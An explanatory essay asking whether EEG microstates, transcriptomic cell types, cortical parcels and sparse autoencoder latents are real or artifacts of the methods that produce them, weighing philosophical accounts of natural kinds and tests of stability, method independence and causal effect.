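# Are units found by unsupervised decomposition real or artifacts of the method? Tests from neuroscience and neural networks

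## Four kinds of discovered unit and how each is produced

Unsupervised decomposition divides data into groups or components without using known correct answers. Researchers apply it to brains and artificial neural networks because both yield far more measurements than anyone can read, and there is no agreed list of what the measurements contain. This report uses "unit" for any of four products of such procedures. An *EEG microstate* is a pattern of voltage across the scalp, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG), that reportedly lasts about 60 to 120 milliseconds before another replaces it. A *transcriptomic cell type* is a group of cells that an algorithm has clustered by the genes they express. A *parcel* is a region of the brain whose activity or connections are alike throughout, and a *parcellation* is a complete map of parcels. A *latent* is one learned component of a sparse autoencoder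 (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, such as a language model. In each field, researchers disagree about whether the units exist in the brain or network under study or are artifacts of the method, which other equally reasonable settings would remove or change.

The dispute arises because these procedures return units whatever data they receive. K-means, the simplest clustering algorithm and a relative of several described below, shows why. The analyst picks a number K. The algorithm places K centres among the data points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum

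$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in C_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$. This sum has a minimum for any data and for any K up to the number of points. Scatter a thousand points evenly over a square, set K to four, and four clusters come back, each with a neat border against its neighbours. A good fit does not help much either. The lowest achievable value of the sum never rises as K grows, so the share of variation that the best clusters reproduce (the *explained variance*) tends to climb with every cluster added, real or not.

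*Phiclust* (Mircea, Hochane and colleagues, 2022) points out that every existing algorithm for clustering gene expression data has adjustable parameters, and that dividing the data too finely produces many clusters driven purely by technical noise. The same is true of dictionary methods such as SAEs, where an analyst who chooses 16,000 latents gets 16,000 directions.

Getting units back is therefore not evidence for or against their existence. The evidence has to come from tests, and to judge a test, one needs to know what each procedure assumes before it is applied to any data.

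### EEG microstates

Dietrich Lehmann came to microstates by viewing EEG as maps of the voltage at every electrode at one moment, rather than as traces of the voltage between two points on the scalp over time. In 1971, as Michel, Brechet and colleagues (2024) recount in *Current State of EEG/ERP Microstate Research*, he observed that the peaks of the alpha rhythm (an oscillation of 8 to 12 cycles a second, strong in people resting with closed eyes) "remain at one electrode position for a relatively long time" and then move quickly to another.

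In 1987 Lehmann, Hisaki Ozaki and Ivan Pal turned the observation into a method. *Spontaneous and Information-Triggered Segments of Series of Human Brain Electric Field Maps*, by Lehmann, Brandeis and colleagues, summarises the 1987 study. The team recorded from 16 electrodes over the back of the head in six resting people. They reduced each map to the positions of its highest and lowest voltage. They ignored which was which, because the alpha rhythm reverses the field's sign within each cycle but largely preserves its shape. A segment ended when either position moved outside a preset window of about one electrode's distance. Segments lasted 210 milliseconds on average, and the field changed in steps rather than gradually. The team suggested that the stable field patterns might be the building blocks of the brain's information processing, the "atoms of thoughts".

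The window was a weak point because its size partly determines how long a segment lasts. *EEG microstates as a tool for studying the temporal dynamics* (Michel and Koenig, 2017) reports that researchers never settled on a size, and that the method failed on fields with more than one peak or trough. In 1995, Roberto Pascual-Marqui and colleagues replaced this method with clustering of whole maps, which is still the usual procedure.

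The analyst begins by computing *global field power*, the standard deviation of the voltage across the $N$ electrodes at each moment:

$$\mathrm{GFP}(t)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(v_i(t)-\bar v(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $v_i(t)$ is the voltage at electrode $i$ and $\bar v(t)$ is the mean over all electrodes. The power is zero when every electrode has the same voltage and large when the voltages differ widely. The analyst then keeps only the voltage maps at the moments when power peaks, because the signal stands out best from the noise there. *Frequency Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Wakefulness and NREM Sleep* also assumes that the map is stable at each peak.

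Next comes a modified k-means. In the form given in *Network oscillations imply the highest cognitive workload and lowest cognitive control*, it minimises

$$F=\frac{1}{T(N-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl\lVert V_t-\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{kt}\Gamma_k\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

$V_t$ is the map at time $t$, $\Gamma_k$ is the $k$-th template map, and $a_{kt}$ is the strength of that template at that time. The microstate model requires all but one of the $a_{kt}$ to be zero at each moment. The remaining one may be negative, so a map and its sign-reversed copy fit the same template equally well, and the method ignores polarity. K-means can give different results from different random starts, so analysts run it repeatedly (five times in the sleep study, a hundred in the other) and keep the best run.

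Finally the analyst goes back to the full recording and labels every time point with the template that correlates best with the momentary map. An unbroken run of one label is a microstate. Many analysts also smooth the labels, because around each reversal of sign the field is weak and noisy and the best-fitting template flickers. Without smoothing, microstates come out shorter. The usual measure of fit, printed in *Sequential syntax of EEG microstates captures the temporal dynamics of inhibitory control*, is the global explained variance,

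$$\mathrm{GEV}=\frac{\sum_t \mathrm{GFP}(t)^2\,r(t)^2}{\sum_t \mathrm{GFP}(t)^2},$$

where $r(t)$ is the correlation between the map and its assigned template. Moments with a strong field count for more.

An early hint that about four templates would suffice came from *Adaptive segmentation of spontaneous EEG map series* (Wackermann and colleagues, 1993), which reduced each map to two points, the centroids of its positive and negative potential. According to Michel and Koenig, between two and six classes, 3.7 on average, covered 90% of the time analysed. Several later studies, beginning with one by Thomas Koenig and colleagues in 1999, arrived at four using a cross-validation criterion. Koenig labelled the maps A to D, and later researchers kept the labels. A and B run along the two diagonals of the head, C runs from front to back, and D peaks over the front and centre.

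The criterion multiplies the variance that the K templates leave unexplained by a penalty, $\bigl(\tfrac{N-1}{N-1-K}\bigr)^2$, where N is the number of electrodes, and selects the K with the lowest product. With the 19 electrodes of Koenig's study, moving from four templates to seven lowers the product only if it removes about 38% of the variance still unexplained. The threshold falls to about 10% with 64 electrodes and 3% with 204. Electrode counts can't be the whole explanation, since one of the studies that arrived at four templates used 64, but the K that the criterion selects depends on the number of electrodes as well as on the brain.

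Many researchers then fixed the number of maps at four so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, which is partly why four maps appear regularly in the literature. Michel and Koenig prefer to estimate the number separately for each dataset. Using data from 164 people recorded with 204 electrodes, their group combined eleven criteria and arrived at seven maps.

### Transcriptomic cell types

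Santiago Ramón y Cajal and his contemporaries sorted neurons by shape, and later physiologists sorted them by how they fire. Single-cell RNA sequencing, which arrived in 2009, made it possible to sort neurons by gene expression. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, called transcripts, and the technique counts the transcripts of thousands of genes in one cell at a time. By 2016 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues had divided about 1,600 cells from the mouse visual cortex into 49 types.

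Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, extended the approach to the whole adult mouse brain, pooling cells from male and female animals. They sequenced about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of the number in one mouse brain, and kept about 4 million. The atlas has four nested levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters.

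The raw material is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Analysts first discard damaged cells and "doublets", which are two cells that the machine has read as one. They then select the genes that vary most and apply principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of correlated columns with a few dozen that retain most of the variation. In this reduced space they find each cell's nearest neighbours and join the cells into a graph. Yao and colleagues weight the link between two cells by the overlap of their neighbourhoods, the Jaccard similarity:

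$$J(i,j)=\frac{|N(i)\cap N(j)|}{|N(i)\cup N(j)|}$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of cell $i$. The Leiden algorithm then searches the graph for communities, groups of cells with many more links among themselves than a random arrangement would produce.

The number of clusters follows from a rule about when to merge them, rather than being chosen in advance. Yao and colleagues merged two clusters unless enough genes clearly separated them. The separation score had to reach 150, and each gene could add at most 20 points, so any two surviving clusters differ in at least eight genes. The program then repeated the procedure inside each cluster until it found no further divisions. To build the upper levels, the team compared clusters by the activity of their transcription factors (genes that switch other genes on or off), because these captured the broad relationships best.

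The program ran without human intervention, but people made many of the decisions around it. In one of the two main datasets, Yao and colleagues identified 933 clusters as noise, mostly doublets and degraded cells, and removed them before combining the data. These clusters had met the same statistical criteria as the others, so a cluster can pass the algorithm's test without corresponding to any kind of cell.

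The team also had a second dataset that recorded each cell's location in the brain. Some clusters of astrocytes and related cells did not capture gradients visible in this spatial data, so the team clustered those cells again, along with a few mixed groups from the hindbrain, and lowered the required score from 150 to 80. They also treated absence from the spatial data as one sign that a cluster was noise. This is sensible, but it means that agreement with spatial position is no longer a fully independent check, at least for these clusters.

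### Parcels of cortex

Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cortex in 1909, based on where the layering of cells changes in stained slices of brain. Modern parcellations mostly use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of living people. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation, an indirect and slow sign of neural activity, at many thousands of locations. In 1995 Bharat Biswal reported that fMRI signals from separate motor regions slowly rise and fall together even while a person lies at rest. Researchers could then relate parts of the brain to one another without setting the person a task.

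To build a parcellation from such data, the analyst takes the activity $x_i(t)$ at each location $i$ and computes its correlation with the activity at every other location:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar x_i)(x_j(t)-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar x_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (x_j(t)-\bar x_j)^2}}$$

A location's connectivity fingerprint is the full list of its correlations. Two locations with similar fingerprints fluctuate with the same other locations, and may communicate with them.

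Some analysts then cluster the fingerprints, with k-means or a related method, so that locations with similar fingerprints share a group. A group need not be in one piece, and is often a network scattered over the cortex. In 2011 Thomas Yeo and colleagues published two such divisions, with 7 and 17 networks, which break up into 51 and 114 connected patches respectively. Other analysts measure how abruptly the fingerprint changes between each location and its neighbours, and draw borders where the change is sharpest, which is close to what Brodmann did by eye. Evan Gordon and colleagues obtained 333 parcels this way in 2016.

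Clustering assumes that a region is a set of similar points, while boundary mapping assumes that it is whatever lies inside an edge. The two should agree on data with sharp edges and uniform interiors. Where the fingerprint changes gradually, clustering will still draw a border somewhere. In 2018 Alexander Schaefer and colleagues combined both aims in one objective and released versions with 100 to 1,000 parcels, leaving the user to choose. One defence of this is that the brain is organised at several scales, so no single number is right. But a parcellation that is acceptable at every number of parcels gives no particular reason to believe that any one border is real.

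### Latents of sparse autoencoders

The problem is different in artificial networks, where researchers can read every neuron exactly. They would like each neuron to stand for one *feature*, a variable that the network represents, such as whether the input contains a dog or French text. This seems to be rare in language models, where most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

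Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the explanation that motivated SAEs, while crediting earlier writers with the idea. They start from the view that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the activation vector is

$$h=\sum_i f_i w_i .$$

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks use this to represent more features than they have neurons. The features then interfere with one another, since activating one looks like slightly activating others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so the interference does little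 harm.

For example, a network can store two nonnegative features in one dimension as $h=f_1-f_2$. The positive part of $h$ then gives $f_1$, and the positive part of $-h$ gives $f_2$. This is exact unless both features are active at once, when they partly cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for this case. As the features grow sparser, such a nonlinear decoder recovers nearly all the variance, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

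Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. So superposition does occur in trained networks, at least in networks this small with features that the experimenters put in. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also have trouble defining a feature. They prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but they acknowledge that this is slightly circular.

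Suppose the hypothesis is right. Then the activations are sums of a few directions from a long and unknown list, and to interpret the network one must recover the list. Neuroscience already had a method for that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace SAEs directly to the sparse coding model that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. Olshausen and Field described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of basis images, $I\approx\sum_i a_i\phi_i$, and chose basis images $\phi_i$ and weights $a_i$ to minimise

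$$\lVert I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on weights that differ from zero. The basis images that emerged were small, localised, oriented stripes, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Physiologists had measured those cells decades earlier, so this dictionary came with something to compare it with.

An SAE applies the same objective to an activation vector $x$ of a network. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

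$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\bigr)$$

$$\hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The result, $z$, lists how strongly each latent is active and is usually much longer than $x$. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which are the learned directions. Each latent has one column, weighted by its entry in $z$. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes total latent activity, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Designers usually fix the columns at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$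 and lengthening the columns to match, without making $z$ sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

An SAE differs from Olshausen and Field's 1996 method mainly in its encoder. Olshausen and Field solved a small optimisation problem to find the weights for each image. An SAE computes the weights for each activation in a single pass, which is less exact but fast enough for billions of activations. Teams at Anthropic and elsewhere applied SAEs to small language models in 2023, and by mid-2024 to models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's largest dictionary for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents.

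The loss does not depend on what the larger network does with $x$ afterwards. Training keeps a direction because it helps reconstruct the activations from a few active latents, whether or not any later layer uses it, so latents and features need separate names.

### What the analyst chooses

Microstate analysis and SAEs have nearly the same objective. Both describe a vector as a weighted sum of templates with most weights at zero. The microstate model has exactly one nonzero weight and treats the remainder as noise, whereas an SAE can have several. Cell types and the usual parcels are also exclusive labels, since a cell belongs to one cluster at each level of the hierarchy and a location belongs to one parcel. The labels from these three methods therefore cannot represent a mixture or a gradual transition, and an SAE can represent one only as a sum.

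| | Number of units | Sparsity | Distance or fit | Data | Form of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG microstates | K, often four by convention | Fixed at one template per moment | Spatial correlation, ignoring polarity | Electrodes, frequency band, peaks or all time points, smoothing | Exclusive labels in time |
| Cell types | Follows from the merging rule and minimum cluster size | Fixed at one cluster per cell at each level | Distance in reduced gene space, then shared neighbours | Genes selected, cells discarded, brain regions sampled | Exclusive labels in a nested hierarchy |
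| Parcels | K, or a threshold for borders | Fixed at one parcel per location | Similarity of connectivity fingerprints | Rest or task, type of scan, spatial smoothing, people averaged | Exclusive labels in space |
| SAE latents | Length of $z$ | Set by $\lambda$ or $k$ | Squared reconstruction error | Layer of the network, text supplied, amount of training | Sums of several components |

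## Deciding what it would mean for a unit to be real

A researcher who calls a microstate real may mean that the brain switches between distinct states and that this pattern marks one of them. They may also mean something much weaker, that labelling the pattern helps predict something about the person. These claims need different evidence. Philosophers of science have long studied a closely related question about *natural kinds*, categories whose members belong together because of how the world is. Each of their accounts implies different things to test.

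Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), contrasts the atoms of uranium-238, which form a kind, with the atoms of all elements whose English names begin with "b", which don't. Most philosophers accept at least one condition for a kind, *projectibility*, which means that knowing something belongs to the category must support predictions about its other properties. We can predict that a sample melts at 1,560 kelvin if we know it is beryllium, but knowing that a plant has pink flowers is very little help in predicting its other properties. Accounts of kinds differ on what must be true of the world for such predictions to work.

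### Accounts of natural kinds

Essentialists hold that every kind has an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines as a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for membership. Many add that the essence must be intrinsic and microscopic. Electrons fit this view well, since every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, and anything with those three properties is an electron. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2015) explains that the view is attractive because an essence accounts for the way a kind's other properties occur together.

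Essentialism about kinds fits biology badly, because members of a species vary a great deal and biologists do not believe that each species has its own genetic sequence. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds*, recounts how T. E. Wilkerson nevertheless treated species as kinds with genetic essences. John Dupré objected that a theory meant to illuminate science should show some acquaintance with the last hundred years of it. Wilkerson then kept the essences but stopped treating species as kinds, and concluded that biological kinds are often much narrower, some with a single member. Cells are more like species than electrons in this respect. Two neurons in one transcriptomic cluster do not have identical transcript counts, so an essentialist will probably have to say that the mouse atlas contains no kinds.

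In the late 1980s, Richard Boyd relaxed the demand for shared properties. He defined a kind as a *homeostatic property cluster*, meaning a set of properties that often occur together and a mechanism that causes them to do so. No member needs all of the properties. Animals of one species resemble one another because they interbreed, face the same selection and develop under the same constraints, and the species is still a kind if a few individuals are atypical. Because the mechanism produces the resemblance, it is reasonable to expect the next animal to be similar.

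Slater argues in *Natural Kindness* that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a kind to hold together. A thermostat does not guarantee a steady room temperature, because it works only while it has power. And a species of bird may hold together long enough for an ecologist to rely on it, even while natural selection is splitting it by favouring both short and long beaks. Slater also discusses a problem that Carl Craver raised. If a kind is whatever one kind of mechanism sustains, we have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind, which raises the original question again. Treating each individual mechanism as its own kind does not solve this, because the liver cells of two people would then be different kinds of cell.

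Slater's own account keeps the cluster and drops the mechanism. The properties must be *cliquishly stable*, meaning that finding some of them is a good sign that the rest are present too. Let $F$ be a cluster of properties, say P, Q, R, S and T, and let $F_1, F_2, \ldots$ be smaller selections from it. The core of the definition is

$$p\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\;\bigl[(F_1x\Rightarrow Fx)\wedge(F_2x\Rightarrow Fx)\wedge\cdots\bigr]$$

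Here $F_1x\Rightarrow Fx$ means that an object $x$ with the properties in $F_1$ probably has the whole cluster. The box and arrow mean "if $p$ were the case, this would still hold". The formula must be true for every supposition $p$ that is relevant to the science in question and consistent with both the laws of nature and the clustering.

The restriction to relevant suppositions lets a science rely on a generalisation that could easily have been false. Slater borrows an example from Marc Lange, the generalisation that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. It holds because the small band that crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the allele for type B, and a slightly different migration would have made it false. A doctor planning a transfusion can still rely on it, since nothing the doctor might do in the hospital would change it. The drawback is that a cluster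 may be a kind for one science and not for another.

The earlier *Cell Types as Natural Kinds* (Slater, 2013) applies the idea of natural kinds to cells. Biologists learn about human muscle cells by studying mouse muscle cells, so cell type supports predictions even across species. But biologists can classify cells by developmental history, structure, function or location, and these four classifications need not coincide. Slater's proposal in that paper is still inspired by Boyd. The 2015 account adds that the properties of some cell types may cluster stably in the body but not in a dish, in which case the kind exists only relative to a setting.

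Kendig and Grey reply, in *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently of Their Metaphysics?*, that nobody can judge whether a cluster is stable without some view of what produces it. This seems right, at least in practice. To say whether a microstate would persist if the person were drowsy, one needs either a recording of drowsy people or a theory of what produces the pattern.

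Khalidi brings causation back into the definition of a kind but doesn't require a mechanism. For him, a kind is a *node in a causal network*, meaning a property or set of properties with causal links to many others. Sometimes one mechanism produces the whole cluster. In other cases one property causes a second, which causes a third, or two properties sustain each other. Different mechanisms can also produce the same kind. Chromosomes determine sex in humans and temperature does so in many reptiles, yet *male* and *female* may still be kinds because they have similar roles in the causal processes of very different animals. Critics object that this definition allows too many kinds, since any property that reliably causes one other would qualify. Khalidi accepts these minimal kinds but replies that they should be rare, because most causes have many effects.

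Another question is how many classifications can be right at once. Dupré defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that the world contains many real similarities and differences and that different interests pick out different ones. Botanists traditionally put onions, garlic and tulips in the lily family, while cooks leave out the tulips, and neither group is mistaken. Khalidi agrees that kinds can cut across one another. A taxonomist groups a lobster larva with adult lobsters, while a developmental biologist groups it with bee larvae, and no single hierarchy contains both groupings. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, goes further and suggests that the search for one theory of all natural kinds may be futile. He thinks philosophers should study each kind together with the scientific, ethical, environmental and other human aims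 that lead people to refer to it.

Pluralism does not make every classification acceptable. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2019), in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, require a classification both to do the job its users want and to have some grounding in the world. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, asks for categories that would serve agents with a wide range of aims and abilities, including ones people do not currently have. Such a category depends little on any one user, whereas a category that works for a single purpose may be almost entirely a product of that purpose.

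### Verdicts on one microstate and one latent

Neither microstate C, the map that runs from front to back, nor an SAE latent that is active mostly on French text does well as an essence. Analysts assign each moment to the best-fitting template, so adding a fifth template can take moments away from C even though nothing in the brain has changed. Which moments count as C therefore depends on which other templates the analyst included, so it is hardly an intrinsic property.

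A latent's encoder weights and bias determine exactly which inputs activate it. A direction picked at random can have an equally exact rule, so having one doesn't show that the network has a corresponding feature. The closest view to essentialism in this field is the theory of atomic features, which holds that a network has one set of indivisible features that every good dictionary should find.

The other accounts give different answers once certain facts are known. Suppose that map C arises from one group of brain regions on some occasions and from a quite different group on others, which is possible because many arrangements of sources inside the head produce the same voltages on the scalp. On Boyd's account, there would then be two kinds, one for each mechanism. On Slater's, there would still be a single kind if the map still predicted how long the state lasts and what tends to follow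 it. On Khalidi's, C would remain a single kind if the two groups of regions had the same effects on the rest of the brain. Khalidi's account also implies that the map itself is not the node, because the voltage on the scalp is a by-product. The node, if there is one, must be the brain activity that produces the voltage.

Now suppose that the French latent is active on French text in every document tested, but that removing its direction from the activations does not change the model's output. Slater's account can accept the latent as real, since its activity reliably indicates several properties of the text. Boyd's can too, provided that some earlier part of the network reliably writes these properties into the same direction. On Khalidi's account, the latent is a poor candidate for a node in the causal graph, because it has causes but no effects.

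A pluralist will be least troubled by a change in the number of units. For example, Michel's group obtained seven maps where others had used four. To a pluralist, both sets may be legitimate if they serve different purposes and both follow real differences in brain activity, whereas an essentialist has to choose between them.

### Whether clustering can find kinds

In 2023 the philosopher David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) reports two objections from Tom Sterkenburg. First, an algorithm needs a measure of distance before it can begin, so if it finds a kind, the credit belongs to whoever chose a suitable distance. Second, clustering has no clear criterion of success, and so no general guarantee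 that its results are right.

For the second point Sterkenburg cites a theorem that Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002. Kleinberg considered any function that takes the distances between points and returns a division into clusters, and asked it to meet three requirements:

- Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.
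- Moving points closer together within clusters, and further apart between clusters, leaves the clusters unchanged.

No clustering function meets all three requirements. The theorem rules out an ideal all-purpose method, but it doesn't show that any particular cluster is an artifact. If the analyst fixes the number of clusters and the second requirement covers only divisions into that number, some simple methods meet all three, though k-means still violates the third.

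In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) argues that nobody should believe that all clustering algorithms identify natural kinds, but that it is much harder to deny that some algorithms identify some kinds. Watson counts the choice of distance measure and the later evaluation as parts of the algorithm, because little would remain of any algorithm without such choices. Watson judges success by whether clusters are stable and whether they generalise to new data, and concludes that clustering, or something like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds.

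Mollema finds both sides too strong. An imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate a kind, so Sterkenburg's demand for guarantees is excessive. But Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so loose that almost any mental sorting would make the claim true. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre, makes the more modest claim that clustering algorithms construct clusters, and leaves it to others to identify these with kinds. Watson concedes much of this by saying that other evidence has to corroborate a clustering. For proposed disease subtypes, for example, one can check whether patients in different clusters survive for different lengths of time.

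The two philosophers disagree less about the units in this report than it may appear. Even if some algorithms find some kinds, we still don't know whether microstate C is one of them. Both philosophers think the answer depends on work outside the clustering step, and they disagree mainly about whether to call that work part of the algorithm.

Statisticians have a version of the same problem when they compare clustering methods on data with known "true" classes. Hennig argues in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that truth in clustering depends on the context and on the purpose of the analysis. In *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), Hennig distinguishes "realist" aims, where the clusters should match some structure in the world, from "constructive" aims, where the researcher needs to divide the data for practical reasons. Two analysts who want different things from clusters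 can both be right about the same data. If the points form one long, thin ribbon with no gaps, an analyst who wants gaps between clusters should report one cluster, while an analyst who wants each point to lie close to the centre of its cluster should cut the ribbon into several pieces.

*Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) draws almost the same distinction, between finding groups and constructing them. It adds that researchers cannot find groups from the data alone and must also assume something about how the true categories would appear in the measurements. K-means, for example, assumes compact clusters, but a real brain state could violate that assumption by drifting slowly through a range of maps.

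Hennig treats natural kinds as a human construct, but one that reflects the experience that reality makes some distinctions seem inevitable, whatever the observer might prefer. He asks researchers to be open about which idea of a true cluster they are using, and much of the microstate literature would benefit from this. Choosing four maps for comparability with earlier studies serves a constructive aim, so it is odd to cite those maps afterwards as evidence that the brain has four states.

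Some biologists hope to avoid the problem by deriving cell types from the data. Hongkui Zeng, a senior author of the mouse brain atlas, has called for "data-driven computational clustering" of comprehensive and unbiased measurements. Gross (2023), in *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?*, doubts that this can produce a classification free of prior assumptions about biological processes. In practice, Gross argues, biologists choose among clustering methods by checking how well each recovers cell types they already accept. They also seldom accept a new type from RNA alone, and want evidence that the cells do something different.

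Gross also argues more generally that grouping cells by overall similarity assumes that overall similarity exists, when similarity depends on which properties are counted and how they are weighted. Measuring more properties need not help, because distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Some differences also matter more than others. A few genes can change what a cell does, while a cell that is about to divide may differ in many genes from a neighbour of the same type. An algorithm that weights all genes equally cannot tell these cases apart.

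The best defence of the data-driven approach, which Gross takes from Tim Lewens, is to treat its results as a general-purpose classification that biologists revise when it conflicts with other findings. Gross correctly answers that the revised classification will no longer be free of theory, but this does not by itself make its categories artifacts. Astronomers test telescopes on objects they already know, and that does not make the new objects they see artifacts of the telescope. Gross's argument refutes the claim that clustering is neutral but does not settle whether the clusters are real.

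### Units that are useful and perhaps nothing more

A researcher can also define a unit without deciding whether it is real. In *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*, Lubiana and Nakaya propose that a cell type is any class of cells that has an explicit definition, that researchers can identify within a taxon, and that is useful for theory. They allow four varieties, which apply to several species, a single species, populations within a species, or, in the case of the *technotype*, a particular experiment. Researchers can thus name a cluster from one sequencing study without claiming that the next study will find it. Lubiana and Nakaya do not deny that some cell types are natural kinds, but their definition doesn't require it.

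Parcels can be defended in a similar way, as a form of data compression. A scan that covers 60,000 locations on the cortex has about 1.8 billion pairs of locations whose correlation one could compute. Averaging the signal within each of 400 parcels leaves 79,800 pairs, with less noise in each. A good parcellation loses little of the signal in the averaging, and one can measure the loss without assuming that any of the borders are real. But any division into 400 parcels, even one with random borders, reduces the number of pairs equally, so the reduction does not support a particular map. The evidence for a map has to be that it retains more of the signal than other maps do, and even that may show only that it follows a gradient sensibly.

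In machine learning, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025). The team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on concrete problems in AI safety, with measurable tasks to show whether a method helps. Disappointing results with SAEs contributed to the shift. If SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should work well on unfamiliar data. The team had tested this in work it reported in March 2025, using classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests.

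A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, performed the task almost perfectly, even on requests unlike those in its training data. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About twenty latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. A linear probe given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on those requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

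These results are evidence against the dictionaries the team trained and against the hope that latents would be the natural vocabulary for such tasks, but not against the existence of features. If anything, the successful probe supports their existence, since it shows that harmful intent can be read off along some direction in the activations, though not that the model uses that direction. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose argue differently but reach a pragmatic conclusion, that latents are a useful decomposition rather than a full list of what the model uses.

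Anthropic, which had trained some of the largest SAEs, later made a comparable change. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that the team will concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months, because a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Methods that put a model's internal activity into words have gone better, and Anthropic already bases production monitors on them, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main protection. The team is conceding a limit on what researchers can achieve in the time available, which does not settle whether the units are real. A network may have features that nobody manages to list, and a monitor may give useful warnings in words that correspond to no single component.

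So the pragmatic position is sound within its limits, and it may be enough for a laboratory that needs results quickly. But it is weaker than it looks as an argument for or against a unit's existence. Realists reply that it would be a miracle if useful categories matched nothing in the world. This *no-miracles argument*, which Khalidi sets out, has some force when a category succeeds at many unrelated tasks, but little when it succeeds at only one. Postal districts, for example, are useful for delivering letters, but that doesn't show that their borders follow natural divisions in the land.

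### Three demands on a unit

Three demands follow from these accounts. The first is *stability*, meaning that the same unit should reappear when researchers repeat the procedure with a different random seed, data sample or person. Projectibility requires at least stability. If a cell type does not reappear in the next sample of cells, or a microstate in the next group of people, researchers cannot use it to predict anything about them.

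Stability is not sufficient, because a method can make the same mistake every time. If points are spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, k-means with two clusters will cut the rectangle across the middle on nearly every run and with nearly every new sample, although the points contain no division. The second requirement is therefore *independence from the method*. A unit should still appear after a reasonable change in the number of units, the algorithm or the type of measurement, and the method should not return an equally convincing unit from data that contain no such unit.

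The third requirement is *causal effect*, which means that changing the unit while leaving the rest of the system alone should change something else, such as a person's behaviour or a model's output. This requirement comes from the causal accounts, especially Khalidi's.

| Account | Stability | Independence from the method | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essences | Yes, without exceptions | Yes | Yes, if the essence is to explain the kind's other properties |
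| Boyd's property clusters | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Needs a cause behind the cluster, not effects of the unit |
| Slater's stable clusters | Yes, as far as the science in question needs | Yes, for changes relevant to that science | No |
| Khalidi's causal nodes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Pluralism (Dupré, Brigandt) | Yes, within each classification | Only between methods with the same aim | Depends on the aim |
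| Usefulness alone | As far as the use needs it | No | Only if the use is to change the system |

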